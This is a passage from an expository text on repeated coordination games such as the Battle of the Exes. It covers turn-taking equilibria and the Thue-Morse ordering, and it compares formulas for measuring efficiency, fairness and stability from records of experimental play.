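Their example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the tough action is betrayal. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets −1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2.3, and mutual betrayal gives each 2. If the players take turns being the victim, they average 2.5 each, more than they get from steady cooperation. But the victim could get 2 by betraying as well, so taking turns is stable only if the discount factor is above 3/4. At 0.7, being the victim and then the betrayer is worth −1 + 0.7 × 6 = 3.2, while two rounds of mutual betrayal are worth 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4, so the victim does better by betraying too.

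A small change to the Battle of the Exes has the same effect. Lau and Mui discuss two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a bad one and split the catch if they pick the same spot. If the spots are worth 4 and 1, like the coffee shops, a fisherman whose turn it is at the bad spot can get 2 by going to the good one, so rotation needs a discount factor above 1/2. Alternation is so secure in the Battle of the Exes because players who collide get nothing.

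### How identical players start taking turns

To alternate, players must settle who goes first. Two strangers with no way to talk and nothing to tell them apart can't do this in advance, and each would prefer to go first. Lau and Mui point out that Luce and Raiffa guessed in 1957 that players would settle on alternation after some "preliminary jockeying".

Lau and Mui model the jockeying as a strategy. In the first round, each player goes to the better shop with probability *p*. If they end up at the same shop, they randomise again with the same probability. Once they end up at different shops, they take turns, each doing what the other did in the round before. If either player breaks this pattern, both go back to randomising.

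The probability *p* has to make each player indifferent between the shops, as in the one-round game, but now the players compare the long-run value of winning first with the value of winning second. Call these discounted averages *F* and *S*, and let *W* be the value of the game to a player while the pair is still randomising. A player who goes to the better shop wins first with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise collides and has to start again a round later, which is worth δ*W*. A player who goes to the worse shop becomes the second winner with probability *p*, and otherwise starts again. So

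*W* = *p* δ*W* + (1 − *p*)*F* = *p S* + (1 − *p*) δ*W*,

and therefore

*p* = (*F* − δ*W*) / [(*F* − δ*W*) + (*S* − δ*W*)].

There is exactly one solution. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) gives it explicitly for a battle of the sexes in which both players get zero if they fail to coordinate, which has the same payoffs as the Battle of the Exes. With payoffs of 4 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, *p* is about 0.585, compared with 0.8 in a single round. Winning first brings little advantage because the other player wins next, so both players insist less.

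The players reach different shops in any given round with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so this takes 1/[2*p*(1 − *p*)] rounds on average. Here the average is 2.06 rounds, close to the minimum of 2, which they would get by each tossing a fair coin. Each player's expected value at the start is about 2.26 cents a round, about a tenth less than the 2.5 they would get if they could start taking turns at once. If they never took turns and played the mixed equilibrium in every round, each would expect 0.8 cents a round.

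In the Battle of the Exes, the delay grows as the better outcome becomes more valuable relative to the worse one, but Lau and Mui found that this need not happen in chicken. In their example, an unequal outcome is worth 200 in total, two players who both yield get 90 each, and a crash leaves each with 10. When the 200 is split fairly evenly, the players are so wary of crashing that each insists less than half the time, and they often both yield. Making the split more unequal brings the probability of insisting closer to a half, so they settle sooner. Once the split is unequal enough that each insists more than half the time, the delay grows again.

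Lau and Mui assume that the players alternate once they have reached different shops. The players could instead let the first winner win every later round, and the folk theorem gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

### Why efficient play between identical players is fair

The economist V. Bhaskar found such a reason in *Breaking the Symmetry* (1997), which compares a "bourgeois" convention, under which whoever wins first keeps winning, with an "egalitarian" one, under which the players take turns. Suppose the pair plays two rounds of the Battle of the Exes without discounting, and uses the 4/5 mixture in the second round if they tie in the first. Under the bourgeois convention, the first winner gets 8 cents in total and the loser 2. Both players therefore try hard to win the first round, going to the better shop with probability 6/7, and they avoid a tie only 24 per cent of the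 time. Under the egalitarian convention, both get 5 cents whoever wins first. Neither has a reason to prefer winning the first round to losing it, so each can choose a shop by tossing a coin, and they avoid a tie half the time. The expected total for each player is 2.90 cents under the egalitarian convention and 1.83 under the bourgeois one.

Conflict of interest helps the players choose a convention here. If the two shops were equally good, both conventions would give the same payoffs, and two players with no way to talk would have no basis for choosing between them. Even a slight difference between the shops makes the egalitarian convention better for both. Bhaskar (2000), in *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games*, states the general result that if identical players must use identical strategies, an efficient equilibrium has to be egalitarian.

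Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, extend the argument to very patient players and to groups of more than two. They require all players to follow the same plan, so players can behave differently only once their histories differ. Almost every pair of average payoffs is still possible, because patient players can randomise until they reach different shops and then follow any pattern. But the requirement greatly restricts the equilibria. If an arrangement is efficient and gives the first winner a different average payoff from the loser, no equilibrium of this kind has payoffs within some margin of the arrangement's, however patient the players are. In the limit of perfect patience, the only efficient equilibrium payoffs are the equal ones.

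Their proof considers a player who insists on the better shop until the other gives way. If an unequal arrangement were close to efficient, the pair would have to settle quickly, so a player who insisted would lose little from delay and would secure the better role for good. But then both players would insist, and they would not settle quickly.

The effect is large with payoffs of 4 and 1. Suppose the first winner keeps the better shop for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, each player goes to the better shop with probability 0.97 until one gives way, which takes 16 rounds on average, and the game is worth just under 1 cent a round to each of them at the start. More patient players do no better. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fight lasts about 150 rounds and the value is still about 1 cent, which a player could have had by giving way at the start. Turn-taking gives each player more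 than twice as much.

For a simple game with payoffs of 1 and 0, Kuzmics and colleagues also measure how much the restriction rules out. Patient players can sustain every division of the prize and every degree of waste without the restriction, but under it neither the eventual winner nor the eventual loser can expect more than three quarters of the prize. If the players also keep the same probabilities from round to round until they settle, the equilibria cover only a third of the possible payoffs. The general theorem also assumes that these probabilities stay the same, but Kuzmics and colleagues conjecture that it holds without this assumption.

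Binmore needed a norm of fairness to choose among efficient equilibria. Identical players don't need one, because they would lose too much payoff in reaching an unequal equilibrium. Fairness therefore follows from efficiency and stability, but only if nothing distinguishes the players at the start. If one of them has always had the better shop, or arrived in town first, that difference can decide who wins without a fight, and dominance is then as efficient as alternation.

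### Discounting and the Thue-Morse order

Strict alternation isn't quite fair when players discount, because the first winner is always one round ahead. The first winner's payoffs are 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on, with a discounted average of

*F* = (*a* + δ*b*)/(1 + δ),

and the second winner's average is

*S* = (*b* + δ*a*)/(1 + δ).

With payoffs of 4 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the averages are 2.58 and 2.42, a gap of 0.16. The gap shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. Longer turns widen it, so if each player has the better shop for two rounds at a time, the averages are 2.66 and 2.34. Lau and Mui (2005) prove that alternating every round is worth more to both players than any pattern of longer, equal turns, since a smaller gap means less conflict over who goes first.

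A different order does better. Suppose player 1 wins the first round. Player 2 then wins the second, but a win in the second round is worth slightly less, so player 2 is still behind and should win the third as well. Player 1 wins the fourth. If we keep giving the better shop to whoever is behind, the order of winners for very patient players is 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, and so on. This is the Thue-Morse sequence. We can build it by repeatedly adding a copy of the sequence so far with the players swapped: 1, then 1 2, then 1 2 2 1.

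Each doubling cancels most of the advantage that is left. After two rounds the first winner's lead is (*a* − *b*)(1 − δ), after four it is (*a* − *b*)(1 − δ)(1 − δ²), and the next doubling multiplies it by 1 − δ⁴. To turn the final lead into a gap between discounted averages, we multiply by 1 − δ once more:

gap = (*a* − *b*)(1 − δ) × (1 − δ)(1 − δ²)(1 − δ⁴)(1 − δ⁸)…

For payoffs of 4 and 1 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the payoff gap under the Thue-Morse order is about 0.0009 cents, compared with 0.158 cents under alternation. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that the Thue-Morse order has a smaller gap than any pattern that repeats after a fixed number of rounds, if δ is close enough to 1.

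The players can close the gap completely. If δ is exactly 1/2, the first winner need only take the worse shop in every later round, since 4 now and 1 ever after has the same average as 1 now and 4 ever after. Bhaskar shows that for any δ above 1/2, infinitely many patterns are exactly equal, but the players still have to agree on one. An exactly equal pattern also tends to become unequal if δ changes slightly, whereas the Thue-Morse order is nearly equal for all high values of δ.

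A more equal order is worth very little. Even if the players could remove the gap entirely, and so tossed fair coins at the start, the value of the game would rise only from 2.26 to 2.27 cents. The Thue-Morse order is also harder to follow, because the amount a player has to keep track of grows without limit. A player who alternates only has to know whether the pair is still randomising and, if not, whose turn it is. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that for very patient players alternation is the simplest strategy that is an efficient equilibrium, and most pairs in their laboratory chose it.

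### When players can leave

The theory so far assumes that neither player can leave for another partner. Fleischmann and colleagues study repeated games with restarts, a model that Ratip Emin Berker and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2024. Either player can leave after any round and start again with a new partner who knows nothing about the past. A sequence of play is stable if no player can gain by departing from it or by starting again.

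Simple alternation fails this test. In the main version of the model, a player keeps the same role with every new partner, so a player whose role is to win first can earn 4 cents every day by leaving after each win and starting again with someone new. A costly start to each partnership, which Fleischmann and colleagues call hazing, prevents this, and one planned collision at the better shop is enough. A player who leaves after the first win then earns 4 cents every two days, an average of 2 cents a day, compared with an average of 2.5 for staying.

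More generally, they prove that alternation can be stable, fair and as efficient as possible in any symmetric game with a suitable pair of actions to start a punishment. The pair must leave each player with less than half of the largest total, even if that player alone switches to their best alternative. In the Battle of the Exes, colliding at the better shop meets this condition, because a player can get at most 1 cent by moving and half the largest total is 2.5 cents.

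Their definition of fairness ignores the start and compares only what the players get in the long run. This matters in one of their symmetric games, where two partners can earn 99 each by cooperating, but each could get 100 by cheating. The start that deters cheating with the smallest total loss is a single round in which one partner gets 5 and the other 50. Together they lose 143 compared with getting 99 each. Treating each other equally from the first round requires a larger loss of 198, because both get nothing in that round.

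In asymmetric games, fairness may be impossible. Fleischmann and colleagues give this example, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player chooses P | Column player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses P | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row player chooses S | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The row player gets something only if both choose P, and in that case the column player gets nothing. The column player can avoid this by always choosing S, which gives them 1 whatever the row player does, so no stable sequence can include a round in which both choose P. This would also be true if the players could never leave each other, because the column player could still always choose S. Both players' payoffs already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling them would not change this either. The total is 1 in every cell of the table, so all the stable sequences are efficient, but they all leave the row player with 0.

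## Computing efficiency and fairness from a record of play

A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history of a game, but an observer sees only the history that happened. The observer's record lists where each player went in each round and what each player earned. Hawkins and Goldstone devised formulas that compute one efficiency score and one fairness score per dyad from such a record, and later studies of the Battle of the Exes build on these formulas.

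### The two formulas

Efficiency is what the two players earned together, divided by the most they could have earned:

efficiency = (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂) / largest possible total,

where *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the players' total payoffs. Hawkins and Goldstone had some pairs play 50 rounds with payoffs of 4 and 1, and others 60 rounds with payoffs of 2 and 1. The largest possible totals are 250 cents and 180 cents, and the division puts both groups on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of this game pays the pair either the full amount or nothing, so the efficiency score is also the share of rounds that did not end in a tie. We can call these the decided rounds.

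Fairness compares the number of rounds each player won:

win-count fairness = min(*w*₁, *w*₂) / max(*w*₁, *w*₂),

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the numbers of wins. Suppose that in 50 rounds with payoffs of 4 and 1, player 1 wins 24, player 2 wins 16, and 10 are ties. The pair collects 200 of the 250 cents, an efficiency of 0.8, and its fairness is 16/24, or 0.67.

Hawkins and Goldstone call the fairness formula a "normalized payoff ratio", although it counts wins, not money. Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, describe it as the balance between the players' earnings, but explain that a score of 1 means an equal number of wins. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, credit Hawkins and Goldstone with both a ratio of total payoffs and a ratio of how often each player reached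 the prize, collisions included. These ratios can differ widely for the same record, so anyone comparing two studies needs to check what each one counted.

### Wins or earnings

Payoff fairness is the smaller total payoff divided by the larger. The pair in the example earned 112 and 88 cents, so its payoff fairness is 0.79, compared with 0.67 for win counts. If *f* is the win-count fairness, then in the Battle of the Exes

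payoff fairness = (*af* + *b*) / (*a* + *bf*).

Ties do not appear in either measure, because they add nothing to anyone's wins or earnings.

The two measures differ most under dominance, where *f* is 0. Win-count fairness is then 0 at any stakes, while payoff fairness is *b*/*a*, which is 0.25 with payoffs of 4 and 1 and 0.5 with payoffs of 2 and 1. If an experimenter raises the stakes from 2 to 4 and every pair behaves as before, average payoff fairness falls but win-count fairness stays the same. Win-count fairness is therefore better for testing whether stakes change how people share. However, it is the same whether a player earns half or a quarter as much as the partner, so payoff fairness is better for measuring how unequal the players' earnings are.

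Payoff fairness also depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Giving each player an extra cent in every round, regardless of the outcome, doesn't change anyone's incentives or the win counts, but with payoffs of 4 and 1 cents it raises the payoff fairness of dominance from 0.25 to 0.4.

Win counts are an unreliable measure of fairness in games where a round can succeed without a winner. In a game of chicken, for example, both players might get 90 if they both yield, while if only one yields, that player gets 50 and the other gets 150. If both yield in 49 rounds and one player wins the remaining round, win-count fairness is 0, even though their earnings differ by only about 2 per cent. If both yield in all 50 rounds, win-count fairness is undefined. Earnings are therefore a better basis for measuring fairness in chicken, hawk-dove and dividing a sum.

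Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is half the average difference between two people's incomes, divided by the mean income. There are two versions. Sethi (2023), in *Notes on the Gini Coefficient*, explains that the usual textbook version includes each person's comparison with themselves, which is always zero, and the other version leaves these comparisons out. For two players who earn *y*₁ and *y*₂, they come to

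*G* = |*y*₁ − *y*₂| / 2(*y*₁ + *y*₂) and *G*′ = |*y*₁ − *y*₂| / (*y*₁ + *y*₂).

*G*′ is therefore always twice *G* for a dyad. Dominance with payoffs of 4 and 1 gives a *G* of 0.3 and a *G*′ of 0.6, so a reader who doesn't know which version a study used could mistake the same behaviour for two different degrees of inequality.

Ray (2023), in *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient”*, defends *G*, which can't go above 1/2 when there are only two people. Under *G*′, a pair in which one person has everything is as unequal as a population of a million in which one person has everything. Ray thinks this absurd, and argues that a measure shouldn't reach its maximum merely because the group at hand can't be more unequal. Those who prefer *G*′ want the scale to run from 0 to 1 for a group of any size, and Sethi concludes that neither version is uniquely correct. Choosing between *G* and *G*′ doesn't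 affect how dyads rank against each other. Ray's objection still applies to win-count fairness, where dominance scores 0 at every level of stakes only because it is the most unequal pattern the rules allow.

1 − *G*′ is twice the poorer player's share of the money, so it also runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for equal earnings. It always ranks two pairs the same way as payoff fairness, but the averages of the two measures can rank groups of pairs differently. Suppose each round pays one player 4 and the other 1. In group A, half the pairs alternate and half settle into dominance by one player. In group B, one player in every pair gets the 4 in 37 of 50 rounds. Average payoff fairness is 0.63 in A and 0.55 in B, so A looks fairer. The average of 1 − *G*′ is 0.70 in A and 0.71 in B, so B looks slightly fairer.

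An average also hides that group A contains two kinds of pair. Hawkins and Goldstone found that their fairness scores tended, to varying degrees, to cluster at two levels, so they compared groups by ranking the pairs instead of assuming that the scores were normally distributed. Showing the whole distribution of scores is even safer.

### When every round is a tie

If both players go to the better shop every day, neither ever wins or earns anything, and both kinds of fairness come to 0/0. It is better to leave the fairness scores blank for these pairs and report how many there are. A score of 1 would reflect their equal shares, but it would rate complete failure as highly as perfect turn-taking. A score of 0 would group them with pairs in which one player wins every round, though neither player has done better than the other.

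Papadopoulos and colleagues show that counting arrivals gives a misleading score even when the players follow no convention. The count includes trips that end in a collision, so two players who collide 50 times have 50 arrivals each and a score of 1.

Papadopoulos and colleagues study groups of up to ten players, where a single player with no wins would bring the ordinary ratio to 0 however evenly the others shared. They therefore leave players with no wins out of the ratio. The ordinary formula is the right one for two players, because under dominance their rule leaves only the winner, whose wins are divided by themselves, giving a score of 1 instead of 0.

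Pairs with very few decided rounds also get strange scores. After one decided round, fairness is 0 whatever the players intended. Fairness can't reach 1 if the number of decided rounds is odd. With 25 decided rounds, for example, the highest possible score is 12/13, or 0.92.

### What the familiar patterns score

The following scores come from applying the formulas to the patterns of play over 50 rounds with payoffs of 4 and 1, not from experiments.

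| Pattern | Decided rounds | Money collected, in cents | Efficiency | Win-count fairness | Payoff fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 50 | 250 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Alternation | 50 | 250 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 wins for one player, then 25 for the other | 50 | 250 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal-following with a fair signal | 50 | 250 | 1 | about 0.81 | about 0.88 |
| Private coin tosses | 25 on average | 125 on average | 0.5 | about 0.74 | about 0.83 |
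| Equilibrium mixture | 16 on average | 80 on average | 0.32 | about 0.70 | about 0.80 |
| Both always at the better shop | none | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The fairness score for private coin tosses may look surprisingly high. If both players toss coins, they end up at different shops in about 25 of the 50 rounds, and each of those rounds is equally likely to go to either player. The number of wins for player 1 then follows a binomial distribution, the same as the number of heads in 25 tosses, and the expected fairness is

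Σ [C(25, *k*) / 2²⁵] × min(*k*, 25 − *k*) / max(*k*, 25 − *k*),

where *k* runs from 0 to 25 and C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* rounds player 1 wins. A split of 13 to 12 has a probability of 0.31 and scores 0.92. A split of 14 to 11 has a probability of 0.27 and scores 0.79, and 15 to 10 has a probability of 0.19 and scores 0.67. More lopsided splits account for the remaining 0.23. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives 0.74.

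The same sum gives the figure for the equilibrium mixture with 16 rounds and the figure for signal-following with 50. The number of decided rounds under random play varies from pair to pair, but allowing for this changes the expected scores by only about 0.01.

Two people who ignore each other can expect a fairness of about 0.74. A pair in which one player wins 24 rounds and the other 16 scores 0.67, which is not enough to conclude either that they are trying to share or that one is exploiting the other. Random play over 25 decided rounds produces a split of 18 to 7 or worse, a fairness of 0.39 or less, about 4 per cent of the time. Only scores around that level or lower are good evidence that a single pair favours one player.

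### Chance-level fairness rises with the number of rounds

The more rounds are decided by luck, the closer the ratio of the two players' win counts comes to 1, so the expected fairness of random play depends on the length of the game.

| Decided rounds | Expected win-count fairness if luck decides each one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.86 |
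| 1,000 | 0.95 |

The chance level's distance from 1 is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. A score of 0.8 is well above chance after 10 decided rounds and well below it after 1,000, so scores from experiments of such different lengths are not directly comparable. Hawkins and Goldstone's use of both 50 and 60 rounds matters little, because with no ties the chance level rises only from 0.81 to 0.82.

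Random play can score highly in a long simulation. When Papadopoulos and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of the Honey-Jar Game, two players who moved at random scored 0.82 for efficiency and 0.97 for fairness. The fairness score is consistent with the binomial calculation, which gives an expected fairness of 0.98 for about 8,150 decided rounds, with individual runs varying by about 0.01.

Random play scores high on efficiency in this game, where two players race towards a single prize and each either moves forward or stays put at every step. A player who arrives alone takes the whole prize, and if both arrive together, neither gets anything. Two random players usually arrive at different times, so they waste the prize less than a fifth of the time. In the Battle of the Exes, two players who choose by coin toss waste it half the time. Chance levels therefore have to be calculated for each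 game, and Papadopoulos and colleagues complain that earlier studies of the Battle of the Exes did not consistently report them.

Ties lower chance-level fairness, because they leave fewer decided rounds. Freire and colleagues simulated pairs of robots that could not learn and had only two reflexes, to head for rewards and to steer away from each other. With payoffs of 4 and 1, these pairs collected 46 per cent of the money and had an average fairness of 0.71. Pairs that could also learn collected 88 per cent but had a slightly lower fairness of 0.68. Freire and colleagues warn that the fairness scores of pairs with many ties rest on fewer rounds. For the reflex-only pairs, 46 per cent of 50 rounds is 23. Luck alone gives a fairness of 0.73 over 23 decided rounds, so these pairs shared about as evenly as chance would produce.

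One way to correct for chance is to rescale the score so that random play gets 0 and perfect play gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level).

Papadopoulos and colleagues correct their own measures of turn-taking for chance, but this correction is doubtful for fairness. In signal-following, luck decides every win, so the expected fairness score after 50 rounds is exactly the chance level, and the correction would turn it into 0. A fairness score at chance level could come from a fair convention, no convention at all, or a weak tilt towards one player. Printing the chance level next to the score is more useful than subtracting it.

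### Baselines for efficiency

The case for subtracting a baseline is stronger with efficiency. Goeree, Holt and Ledyard (2006), in *An Experimental Comparison of the FCC’s Combinatorial and Non-Combinatorial Simultaneous Multiple Round*, a report to the Federal Communications Commission, which auctions radio licences in the United States, set out the reason. An auction is efficient if the licences go to the bidders who value them most, and the usual score divides the value that the auction achieved by the highest value possible. But if we add a constant to all the values, the score rises although the bidding has not improved, because any loss comes from differences between bidders' values and not from their level. So Goeree and colleagues compared each auction with a random allocation, averaging over all 13,080,488 ways of assigning the licences in their experiment:

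efficiency = (actual − random) / (best − random).

The same thing happens in the Battle of the Exes. Suppose a pair plays for payoffs of 4 and 1 cents and avoids a tie in 69 per cent of rounds, the average Hawkins and Goldstone report for pairs who chose simultaneously. The pair's efficiency is 0.69. If both players receive an extra cent in every round, a successful round pays 7 cents in total and a tie pays 2, so the efficiency of the same play rises to 0.78. If we subtract what coin-tossers would earn, the score is 0.38 with or without the extra cent.

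Even advocates of this practice don't always follow it. In a second report to the Commission, *An Experimental Comparison of Flexible and Tiered Package Bidding*, Goeree, Holt and Ledyard (2007) went back to the plain ratio of actual to best value. They report 85.1 per cent for a standard auction and up to 94.0 per cent for one in which bidders could also bid on certain packages of licences. The two formats can be compared because they were tested with the same values, but without the random benchmark the percentages can't be compared with those in the first report.

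We can use an equilibrium as the baseline instead of random play. *The Buck-Passing Game* (2018) sets out the standard ratios for games in which players try to keep their costs low. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. For a game about earnings, we can divide the equilibrium total by the largest possible total. With payoffs of 4 and 1 cents, a single round of the Battle of the Exes gives 0.32 for the worst equilibrium, which is the mixed-strategy one, and 1 for the best. Repeating the game does not lower the worst figure, because each player can secure an average of at least 0.8 cents a round. A pair with an efficiency below 0.32 is thus doing worse than in any equilibrium.

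| Baseline | Efficiency of the baseline | What a score of 0.69 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Earning nothing | 0 | 0.69 |
| Private coin tosses | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The choice of baseline can change what an experiment seems to find. Hawkins and Goldstone's simultaneous-choice pairs had almost the same efficiency at both levels of stakes, 0.69 with payoffs of 4 and 1 and 0.70 with payoffs of 2 and 1. Rescaled with coin tosses as the baseline, these scores become 0.38 and 0.40, so the stakes still make no real difference. But the equilibrium mixture has an efficiency of 0.32 with payoffs of 4 and 1 and 0.44 with payoffs of 2 and 1. With that as the baseline, the high-stakes pairs score 0.54 and the low-stakes pairs only 0.46. Both comparisons are correct, because the pairs collected about the same share of the money at both levels, but the high-stakes pairs did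 so in a game where theory predicts more collisions.

The drawback of the equilibrium baseline is that repeated games have many equilibria. Players who follow Lau and Mui's turn-taking strategy with a discount factor of 0.9 lose about one round in 50, so their efficiency is about 0.98. An efficiency of 0.69 is poor by comparison. The coin-tossing baseline needs no theory of what the players know or expect, and it is more useful for testing whether a pair coordinates at all. The unadjusted score is enough to measure how much money a pair wasted, as long as a tie pays nothing.

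### When agreements have different totals

Every agreement in the Battle of the Exes pays 5 cents in total, so every agreement reaches the largest possible total. In other games the totals differ, and dividing by the largest one gives some pairs an efficiency below 1 even when their agreement is Pareto efficient. For example, if Binmore's Adam and Eve meet every day at place 7, which Nash's solution picks, they collect 56 of a possible 58, an efficiency of 0.97.

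The gap is wider for the hundred tickets worth 1 each to A and 2 each to B. All four divisions are Pareto efficient, but the utilitarian division scores 1, the Nash division 0.94, the Kalai-Smorodinsky division 0.86 and the egalitarian division 0.83. A pair that chooses equal payoffs therefore gets a lower efficiency score for being fair. If payoffs were rescaled so that a ticket was worth 1 to each player, all four divisions would score 1.

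One alternative is to count the rounds that end in agreement. This gives the top score to all the divisions above, but also to a pair that agrees on something wasteful. Another is to measure how far both payoffs could rise in the same proportion. Suppose A and B take 40 tickets each and throw 20 away, which leaves them with payoffs of 40 and 80. Their total is 0.75 of the largest possible total, 160. If they had kept the same ratio and wasted nothing, they could have had 50 and 100, so they got 0.8 of what was available. This second measure doesn't change with the units and is 1 for every Pareto-efficient division. Computing it requires knowing all the payoffs the pair could have reached, and like other ratios it depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale.

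Efficiency also depends on the payoff from a failed round. In Lau and Mui's game of chicken, two players who always yield collect 180 of a possible 200 each round, an efficiency of 0.9. Two players who always crash still collect 20, an efficiency of 0.1. Efficiency in such a game is therefore not the share of rounds without a collision.

Papadopoulos and colleagues show the same effect with three random players in the Honey-Jar Game. When two of the players collide by reaching a prize of 100 together, each gets 33 under one payment rule and 11 under another. The same random play has an efficiency of 0.87 under the first rule and 0.74 under the second. Experiments that pay differently for collisions are better compared by how often the players collided.

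### Totals ignore the order of play

Both scores depend only on totals over the whole record, so the order of the rounds doesn't affect them. If player 1 wins the first 25 rounds and player 2 the next 25, the pair gets an efficiency of 1 and a fairness of 1, the same as a pair that alternates. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which the winners are A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A and so on. Each player wins once in every block of two rounds, so the totals are equal after each block, but neither player wins at regular intervals.

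The order matters to the players. After 25 rounds of the lopsided sequence, player 1 has earned 100 cents. Player 2 has earned 25 and has no guarantee that player 1 will ever give way. An observer who stopped the game then would record a fairness of 0. Weighting the payoffs by a discount factor captures part of the difference between the sequences. With payoffs of 4 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, payoff fairness over the 50 rounds is 0.94 for alternation and 0.32 for the lopsided sequence. However, the result depends heavily on the discount factor, which the observer has to assume.

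Surprisal doesn't separate the two pairs well either, because a long run of wins for one player is nearly as predictable as strict turn-taking. Telling the pairs apart requires a measure of the order of wins.

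## Computing stability from a record of play

Unlike efficiency and fairness scores, a stability score has to use the order of the rounds. Hawkins and Goldstone base theirs on how well an observer could predict each round from the one before it.

### Surprisal and the fitted chain

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log *p*. An event that is certain has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal grows as the event becomes less likely. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so an event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.

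To get probabilities from a record of play, Hawkins and Goldstone fit a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each event depends only on the event before it, or on the last few. Fitting a one-step chain means counting how often each event follows each possible event, including itself. One of their examples is the string ABABAABA, in which each letter could stand for the winner of a round. The players take turns winning, except that A wins both the fifth and sixth rounds. The eight rounds contain seven transitions.

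| Transition | Times it occurs | Fitted probability | Surprisal each time, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| A to A | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| B to A | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 3.25 bits, and dividing by seven gives an average of 0.46 bits (0.32 nats). Perfect alternation scores 0, because each winner is followed by the other. A lower score means more stable play.

This average is an estimate of the chain's entropy rate, which is how uncertain the next event is, on average, to someone who knows the history. Vegetabile, Molet and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains*, use it to measure how predictably mother rodents care for their pups. They write it as

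*H* = −Σ *π*ᵢ *P*ᵢⱼ log₂ *P*ᵢⱼ,

where *π*ᵢ is the share of the time that the chain spends at event *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that event *j* comes next. It differs from the plain entropy of the outcomes, which ignores order. Under perfect alternation each player wins half the rounds, so the plain entropy is 1 bit, the same as if a coin had decided every winner.

### Two ways to encode a round

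The stability score depends on which features of play are recorded. Hawkins and Goldstone first record the outcome of each round: a win for one player, a win for the other, or a tie. This encoding captures alternation but not signal-following, so they also record whether a given player went to the top or the bottom target. Signal-following is perfectly regular in this second encoding, but turn-taking looks random, because the computer put the better reward at the top or the bottom at random.

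They calculate the average surprisal under both encodings and use the lower value, so that a pair can score well with either convention. The table below shows the results for a one-step chain in a very long game with payoffs of 4 and 1.

| Pattern | Outcome encoding, in bits | Direction encoding, in bits | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Signal-following | 1 | 0 | 0 |
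| Dominance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both always at the better shop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 1.22 | 1 | 1 |
| Private coin tosses | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

If both players toss coins, half the rounds are ties and each player wins a quarter of them. The average surprisal of an outcome is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, or 1.04 nats. A direction has two equally likely values, so its average surprisal is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

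Keeping the lower score caps every pair at 1 bit. Two players who avoid every collision by reacting to each other at the last moment, and who are equally likely to win, collect all the money and score 1 bit. Two coin-tossers lose half the money and also score 1 bit. The outcome encoding alone would give the first pair 1 bit and the second 1.5 bits, so reporting both scores is more informative than reporting only the lower one.

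### Missing units

The technical details of the measure are in a supplement to Hawkins and Goldstone's article, and the main text gives neither the base of the logarithm nor the number of past rounds that the chain uses. The average scores of their four groups run from 0.56 to 0.71. If the scores are in bits, even the least stable group averaged well below the 1 bit of random play. If they are in nats, the highest average is above 0.693, the maximum for a chain fitted to a record with two possible directions, so the calculation must have differed from the one described here. Averages can exceed this maximum if, for example, the probabilities for each round come only from earlier rounds.

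A reader can still rank the four groups, because changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every score by the same number. Hawkins and Goldstone also found the same results with many different numbers of past rounds. But the main text doesn't give enough information to tell how far any group was from random play.

Comparisons between studies are riskier. Freire and colleagues used the same measure on simulated pairs and got averages between 1.09 and 1.18, above the limit for the direction encoding in either unit. Scores this high are possible if they used only the outcome encoding, in bits. They conclude that their simulated players were less stable than people, but if the two studies calculated the scores differently, some of the difference comes from the calculation.

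### Regular play that scores badly, and bad play that scores well

Alternation, dominance and endless ties all have a surprisal of 0, so low surprisal is a good sign only if the pair's efficiency and fairness are also high.

The average also doesn't show when the irregularity happened. If one player wins the first 25 rounds and the other the next 25, the only surprising event is the change of winner, and the score is 0.12 bits. A pair that alternates for 50 rounds but once lets the same player win twice in a row also scores 0.12 bits. A pair that ties ten times and then alternates perfectly for 40 rounds scores 0.10, slightly better, although the pair lost a fifth of the money. Plotting the surprisal of each round shows these differences. Freire and colleagues did this for two of their simulated pairs, and in both the surprisal dropped once a convention formed, which was turn-taking in one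 pair and dominance in the other.

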